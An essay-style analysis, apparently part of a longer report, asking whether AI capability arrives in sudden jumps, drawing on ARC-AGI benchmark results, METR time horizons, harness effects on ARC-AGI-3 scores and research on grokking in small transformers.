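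OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and the test puzzles use different rules, but knowing the format still gives a model an advantage. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives results for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which had no direct training on ARC. That model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It also had less computation per answer, and OpenAI had adjusted it for use as a product, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing ARC training. Even so, 41% is eight times GPT-4o's score, so practice on the public puzzles explains at most part of o3's success.

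### How reasoning models gain from more computation

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes o1 as trained to emulate reasoning and given extra time to write and refine that reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has not published the full details, but the general method is well known.

1. Developers start with a pretrained language model.
2. The model writes long chains of reasoning for problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming.
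3. Training makes the chains that ended in correct answers more likely and the others less likely.
4. Over many rounds the model picks up habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or trying a different approach.

Once the model is trained, users can raise its scores by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. ARC Prize's two o3 runs show the effect of more attempts, because the totals it reported imply that each attempt was the same length in both runs.

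| | Cheaper run | Expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, six attempts give a 26% chance of at least one correct answer, and 1,024 attempts make one practically certain. The system must still recognise the correct attempt, which is fairly easy on ARC puzzles because a wrong rule usually fails on at least one of the example pairs.

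The formula also implies that with 1,024 attempts, o3 should have found the answer to nearly every puzzle on which it had even a 1% chance on each attempt, yet one puzzle in eight stayed unsolved. On those puzzles, o3 either almost never found the rule or failed to recognise a correct answer when it had one. Between the two runs, each tenfold increase in computation added only about five points to the score. Chollet noted that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

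Programmers outside the AI companies can get a similar effect by writing software that makes a model check and revise its answers. The company Poetiq did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor test, from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

### New idea or more scaling

Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs. Earlier models fetched whichever program matched the prompt and ran it, so they failed when a puzzle needed a new combination. He guessed that o3 builds new combinations by searching through possible chains of reasoning, using some kind of evaluator to identify the promising ones. He thinks that more computation could never have got these results from GPT-4, and that further progress depends on new ideas.

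The pretraining record supports him. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so the difference between GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 75.7% came from later training and from computation at the time of use. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument for a jump were both correct here, because scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 did not solve the puzzles and a different way of training did.

But the idea was a new way to use an existing kind of network, and it worked because developers could now scale the computation they put into reinforcement learning and into each answer. The idea also had a weaker form before o1, since people had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, with more modest gains. Chollet and colleagues credit both "the invention and scaling" of chains of reasoning, and rank them with the invention and scaling of transformers. That seems right, so reasoning models should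 count as an example of both a new idea and scaling.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules, and at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 2.9% at best. Four months earlier, Chollet had written that o3 fixed the fundamental limitation of language models, but the idea behind it was enough to solve about half of the older puzzles and almost none of the new ones. This is strong evidence against step 4, the claim that a missing idea works nearly as soon as somebody finds it.

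The scores then rose for a year and a half. The table combines figures from ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores by model, and includes two winning competition entries.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, medium setting | 2.9% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
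| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

Scores rose very fast, but they rose at several companies at about the same time. In November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within two points of each other. Cheaper models followed a few months behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small scored 40.1% in July, and its successor scored 81.7% in November. This fits the smooth view's prediction that a method improves over several versions while competitors stay close. Companies publish little about their training, so a less visible new idea may have contributed, but if so, it gave none of them a lasting lead. On ARC-AGI-1, models from all three companies now score 98.5%, which is probably close to the maximum.

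Competition entries must run offline, so they can't call a commercial model. The 2025 winner generated many artificial puzzles to train its model, then trained it a little further on each test puzzle's example pairs before answering. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the secret puzzles, which ended the competition on this test. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

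Some of the systems that do well on ARC are tiny. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle, and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A program can beat GPT-4o on ARC by a wide margin without being able to write a sentence. A jump in ARC scores is therefore good evidence that systems have got better at finding rules in grids, but weak evidence of the broad rise in ability that step 5 requires.

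### Whether knowledge limits reasoning

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that the best models' reasoning was still limited by what the models knew, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. The models were reliable where pretraining had covered the subject well and the answers could be checked.

Chollet and colleagues cited a reasoning log in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on plenty of ARC data. That training could help it solve secret puzzles that resemble the public ones, even if it had never seen the secret ones. The researchers thought this was raising scores but could not say by how much.

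The best ARC-AGI-2 score in their report was 54%, from Poetiq's software running on Gemini 3 Pro. Ten months later GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, so ARC-AGI-2 is no longer an example of something people can do and AI systems can't. This does not refute the claim about knowledge, because the models might have gained coverage of such puzzles instead of learning to do without it. Developers can produce ARC-like puzzles in bulk, as the 2025 competition winner did, and outsiders don't know how many the leading companies used. By Chollet's definition, practicing on them can raise a model's skill without making it more intelligent.

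The January report had predicted something like this, saying that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 was now mostly an engineering problem and that only efficiency still needed new science. The forecast about accuracy was correct, which counts in favour of the report's understanding of the models. But if good coverage can explain any high score and poor coverage any low one, ARC-AGI-2 can no longer test the coverage explanation. Testing it requires a kind of puzzle that developers have had no chance to practise, which the interactive ARC-AGI-3 was meant to provide.

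### METR's time horizon

If o3 was a jump in general ability, it should also stand out on broader measures. METR's time horizon is one of the best known. METR gives AI systems software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

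P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) credits the method with putting ability on a scale that anyone can interpret.

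The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, which put it some 37 years ahead of the earlier trend for language models on that benchmark. On the wider range of work covered by METR (2026), it was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. METR estimates o3's horizon at 121 minutes, about double the 60 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released about seven weeks earlier. From 2019 to 2025 a doubling had taken 196 days on average, about five months longer than that.

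A similar measure built on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives much the same result for o1. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview, with an overall doubling time of 4.8 months. o1-preview came about four months earlier than growth at that rate from GPT-4 would predict. The human times are a language model's estimates, so the four-month figure is rough.

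The rate of progress may have changed more than the level. Ryan Greenblatt considered both possibilities in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), where he put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. However, he thought the 2025 data were consistent with a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the older rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. He thought very early automation of AI research, before 2028, would probably need a breakthrough that broke the trend.

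Greenblatt was roughly right about the rest of 2025. Between o3 in April and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, the horizon went from 121 to 320 minutes, doubling every 158 days. Growth then sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's November 2026 update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At Greenblatt's rate, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to about 18 hours by the time GPT-6 appeared in September 2026, compared with the roughly 40 hours in a work week.

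The exact rates are uncertain. When METR replaced part of its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the models had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had human timings, and METR called results above 16 hours unreliable on that set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, therefore used a new set with much longer tasks, but changing the task set can itself shift the trend.

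Progress on other tests also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many of these tests on one scale and finds that progress became 1.95 times faster after April 2024. That is five months before o1's release, so reasoning models may not be the whole cause, though a fitted date like this is imprecise.

METR's newer tasks also bear on the claim that models need checkable answers. The older tasks all had automatic scoring, which is where reinforcement learning works best. For the November update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.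 Two tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that a model can handle a week of programming and still lack the judgement to choose which programs are worth writing.

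## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize designed the games to be new to developers as well as to models. The best model at the time scored 0.5%, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. This looks like the sudden jump the argument predicts, but part of the rise came from a change in what the testing software let models remember, and broader measures of ability moved much less.

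### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, use an undo button and click any cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Models receive a short message that they are playing a game and should try to win, but nobody tells them the rules or what counts as winning. A player has to explore, guess the goal, form a theory of how the game works and plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

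ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, all made by human designers. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for an offline competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the older puzzles. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid resembling existing video games. They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

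### Squared scores and the human baseline

About ten people tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two people finished all its levels the first time they saw it.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes,

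level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model used and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as they did scores 25%. ARC Prize caps the level score at 115% and stops the model once it has used five times h, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, a model that finishes only the first three levels, as efficiently as people, gets (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. With twice as many actions it gets 7%.

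Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%, which holds only because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize changed it to the median in April.

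momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get an impressive result. momom2 objects to the squaring and to the heavy weight on late levels, and estimates that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI later estimated 48% from ARC Prize's own records of the public games.

The criticism of the 100% is right, but the scoring rule doesn't explain why models did so badly. Every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so a model with a total of 0.43% completed at most 11% of the levels by weight and failed the rest. The squaring matters more for good players, because it makes progress near the top look steeper than progress near the bottom. A model that goes from five times the human number of actions to twice gains 21 points, while one that goes from twice to parity gains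 75.

### Wrong theories in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was recognizing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another dips it in paint. It never combined these findings to copy the target pattern in the corner.

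Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, and other games for Tetris or Frogger. A slight visual resemblance was enough to make it test rules that didn't apply.

Beating a level could also reinforce a model's mistake. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

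Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but kept switching between them. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

These failures fit step 1 of the argument well. The models could see the board and describe what changed, but they couldn't come to understand an unfamiliar game the way people do. However, a player who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also keep returning to the same question, and in July OpenAI found that something like this was happening to its models.

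### How much of the gap was lost memory

A model's harness is the software around it in a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize used one simple harness for every company's models so it could compare them fairly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only the moves and brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually could no longer see its early moves.

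OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One carries the model's reasoning over from each move to the next. The other, compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote roughly a sixth as much text.

The share of Sol's gap that lost memory explains depends on which human baseline is used. The two settings added 25 points. Sol had been 87 points short of a perfect score, which represents the official baseline, and about 35 points behind OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Lost memory therefore accounts for 29% of the first gap and 72% of the second, so the harness caused most of Sol's deficit against the average tester but not most of its deficit against the official baseline.

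ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the effect on a stronger model. By September, ARC Prize had a second harness, the provider adapter, which preserves reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the hidden games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
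| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning hardly matters when Astra uses the adapter. Without the adapter, Astra does better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness lets it carry forward.

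Memory doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol, however. The model itself had improved a great deal in two months. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. When both models could keep their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored over 98% on the harder hidden ones.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It argues that the standard harness treats all companies alike and that a general AI should manage with its own notes. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, however, Chollet rejects software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. His standard seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next and nobody regarded that as outside help.

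Models can score much higher with software written specially for the games. In the *ARC-AGI-3* report, a harness from Duke University took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such software contains its designers' knowledge of particular games.

Later harnesses were more general. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Opus 4.8 reached 99% on the public games, with help from Fable 5 on games where it had scored below 80. Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the hidden games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because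 the public games are easier and developers can study them. Even so, by July existing models could play unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people when software made them write down and test their theories.

This counts against the claim in step 4 that a missing ability appears in nearly finished form. Here the ability first appeared in a clumsier form that needed outside help. momom2 had predicted that the test would become easy once training taught models to set up such a process for themselves. The *ARC-AGI-3* report predicts the same pattern and cites the path from step-by-step prompting to o1 as the precedent.

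### The scores in order

The table shows scores for the two harnesses separately. All scores are for hidden games. The scores from October on come from Faisal, except Fable 5.2's score with the adapter, which is its best result in ARC Prize's list.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
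| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5's 30.2% belongs in the standard column. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes it as an official score without extra software, and ARC Prize did not report adapter scores until September. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was time to test the model only at high effort, so it might have scored higher at maximum effort.

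The scores in the standard column weren't all measured under the same conditions. Around the time of Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available to Anthropic's models. If it did, Sol's 7.8% is too low, and the gain from Sol to Opus 5 was smaller than it looks.

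When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage made the same mistake. About 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the adapter.

AI Impacts' method gives modest jumps for the standard column, all far short of ten years. Sol was roughly a year ahead of the earlier trend, and Opus 5 was about ten months ahead. Astra was three months ahead if the trend includes Opus 5 and two years ahead if it stops at Sol.

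But that calculation is biased toward the smooth view, because the trend covers only a few months. If ARC-AGI-3 had existed in 2020, models would probably have scored close to zero on it for years, and the rise in July would count as a very large discontinuity, like o3's on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize also built the test around things that models did badly at the time. Scores on a new test of this kind nearly always stay flat at first, so the test alone can't show whether general ability jumped.

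Competitors' results are more informative. Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of Astra's adapter score about six weeks later, and in November Fable 5.2 overtook both Astra models on the standard harness. If OpenAI had found a decisive new algorithm, its lead was short. Smaller developers did not catch up as quickly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at finding rules in still grids evidently doesn't carry over automatically to games that a player has to explore.

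### What Astra did in the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize was surprised to find that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

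The number of actions a player takes is a reasonable measure of how much experience it needs inside a new game, so this is a serious problem for the claim that AI systems need vastly more experience than people to learn anything new. A narrower form of the claim survives, because the count excludes everything Astra learned in training, which involved far more text than any tester had read. Although Astra now used very few moves, it still cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried.

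Astra's notes were unusually precise. In one game it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the positions of their controls, and a plan, such as extending one piece to length 3, retracting another to length 2, and then shortening the first to length 1. It invented a compact notation for this as it played. In July, Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections. In a separate trial where Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, one to handle combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

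In the 160 replays, the earlier models detected what an action did but failed to fit it into a theory, whereas Astra wrote down a theory in a form it could use to plan.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what produced the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but the same could be said of almost any recent model. Pretraining had also been improving unusually fast in 2026. This evidence neither points to a new algorithm nor rules one out.

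Practice on similar games is another possible cause of the improvement. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring and correcting mistakes. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement on those games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

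That looks a lot like the coverage problem with ARC-AGI-2. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one odd game may be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though much smaller. Opus 5 most likely became better at unfamiliar games in general, and better still at games like ARC Prize's. No comparable test shows how far this is true of Astra.

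### Two broad indices, two verdicts

A jump towards general AI should show up outside puzzle games. Two organisations that each combine many tests into a single score disagreed about Astra. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports both results.

Astra scored 169 points on Epoch AI's index, which draws on more than 50 tests. The previous high was 163, according to MindStudio. The top score had risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a six-point gain is about five months of progress at that rate. Subtracting the time since the last record would make Astra's lead over the trend smaller still.

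Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the share of hallucinations, or confidently invented answers, fell from 92% to 51%. But Astra did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The indices cover different tasks, and Epoch had only one programming result for Astra at that point, from a run at medium effort. Programming was where Fable 5.1 did best, so Epoch's figure may have been slightly too high. Even by that figure, the broad gain amounted to only months of progress. The score for learning unfamiliar games rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, while average ability rose by between zero and six points.

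This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of step 5. If learning new tasks efficiently were the only thing AI systems lacked, a system that suddenly got much better at it should have improved at nearly everything. A defender of the jump view could say that the games are too small and tidy to require the kind of learning that matters, or that existing tests mostly measure stored knowledge. Both replies are plausible, but they also imply that ARC-AGI-3 wasn't measuring the missing ability, so its low early scores give little support to step 1.

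### Chollet and Marcus on Astra

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and presented the model as the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", much as Chollet had described o3, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Unlike most jobs, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes unexpectedly.

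Chollet, who had argued for years that the field was on the wrong path, nevertheless brought forward his forecast for general AI because progress had been twice as fast as he predicted. Faster progress doesn't commit him to a sudden arrival. The new forecast does suggest that the recent results had weakened his view that models can reason only about things they already know well. ARC Prize had restated that view in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, five months before Astra did well on games chosen to require almost no knowledge.

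Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had recommended for almost a decade. He has a point, since Astra's best results came with the kind of explicit objects, variables and rules he thought networks needed. But he also thought designers would have to build a symbolic part into the system, and as far as anyone knows, Astra learned to write its notation the same way it learned to write everything else. The results therefore support his view that reasoning requires symbolic models more than his view that designers must build them in. OpenAI has published so little that a more deliberate design remains possible.

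He was less impressed by the claim of general AI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability is. He expected the best performance where answers are easy to check, and many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The two indices fit that expectation fairly well, as does Opus 5's weaker improvement on Witness. Marcus called his comments very tentative and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not.

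### The offline competition and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize's competition offers a check that doesn't depend on what the big companies disclose. Entries run offline on games entrants never see, and the winners must publish their code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

The improvement took several attempts. In a preview competition in August 2025, an earlier system from Tufa Labs won with 12.58% on a smaller set of hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it mostly searched until it found a solution by chance. By June 2026 the team had switched to an open language model with 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize adds that the team's hand-built tools lowered the score. The team credited its gains to better base models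 and to letting the model see images of the board.

Memory also mattered here. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for best paper with a system that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. So a small team with an open model and a good way to keep track of the game could do about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the standard harness, though on different games and with the help of code. The methods that worked on ARC-AGI-3 were evidently not one company's secret, and they improved as ordinary models did.

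ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to measure what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers think AI can now work through open problems once people have stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves.

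The invention gap will be harder to test than game-playing, because somebody has to decide whether an idea is really new. The first scores may well be close to zero, since ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models can't do. A low first score would be weak evidence that closing the gap needs a new algorithm, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started near zero, and a model got a perfect score eight months later.

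## Sudden scores and gradual learning: grokking and emergent abilities

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed inside its models while their ARC-AGI-3 scores climbed to 100%. Researchers can answer that kind of question for much smaller networks. In grokking, a small network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, starts solving problems it never trained on. Emergent abilities are skills that large language models have and smaller ones lack. Both look like sudden generalization, but in both, something else improved gradually before the score rose.

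### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which counting starts over after a fixed number, as hours do after 12 on a clock. In the best-known run, a network with about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network trained on half of all possible equations, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

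A network can get every training equation right by memorizing it, but memorizing doesn't help with equations it hasn't seen. This network had memorized the half of the equations it was trained on within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

Grokking typically happens when the training data are only just sufficient. With more data, accuracy on the training equations and the unseen ones rises together. The time the network takes to generalize grows quickly as the data are reduced. In one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data made this time 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, generalizing from 25% of the equations instead of 30% would take five to eight times as long. On the operation x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized, even with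 95% of the equations.

The forum post *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* cites grokking as evidence that the ability to generalize is "lumpy", meaning that a small input sometimes produces a lot of progress. The post argues that if AI takes off once it generalizes well enough, a small improvement could push it over that threshold.

### The logarithmic time axis

The famous graph of grokking has a logarithmic time axis, where each equal interval is a tenfold increase in the number of steps. If the axis runs from one step to a million, the rise between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 fills only the last sixth, so it looks sudden. The rise took about 900 times as long as memorization, and on an ordinary axis it fills the last nine tenths.

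A commenter on the forum post raised this objection and estimated that grokking starts about 3% of the way through training. Power and colleagues' description suggests closer to 10%. Either way, the network spent most of the run getting better at unseen equations.

The axis exaggerates the speed of the rise, but the delay before it is real. Some abrupt changes also appear on a linear axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed sharply during the same short stretch of training, while the usual loss curve showed no sharp change.

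### How a network adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the four-step method that one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It got nearly all the unseen pairs right after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

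1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k·a/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the answer with the highest total.

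In the simplest case, where k = 1, the numbers 100 and 50 become angles of 100/113 and 50/113 of a turn. These add up to one full turn plus 37/113 of a turn. A full turn makes no difference on a circle, so the answer is 37, which is correct modulo 113.

The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer about 1.4.

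The network learned to use trigonometry without being given any. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it relied on the five frequencies by deleting parts of its output. It did no better than chance without those frequencies, but its loss fell by 70% when they deleted nearly everything else instead.

### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each point in training. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training pairs when it can't use those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

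| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Special measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | Restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Restricted loss keeps falling |

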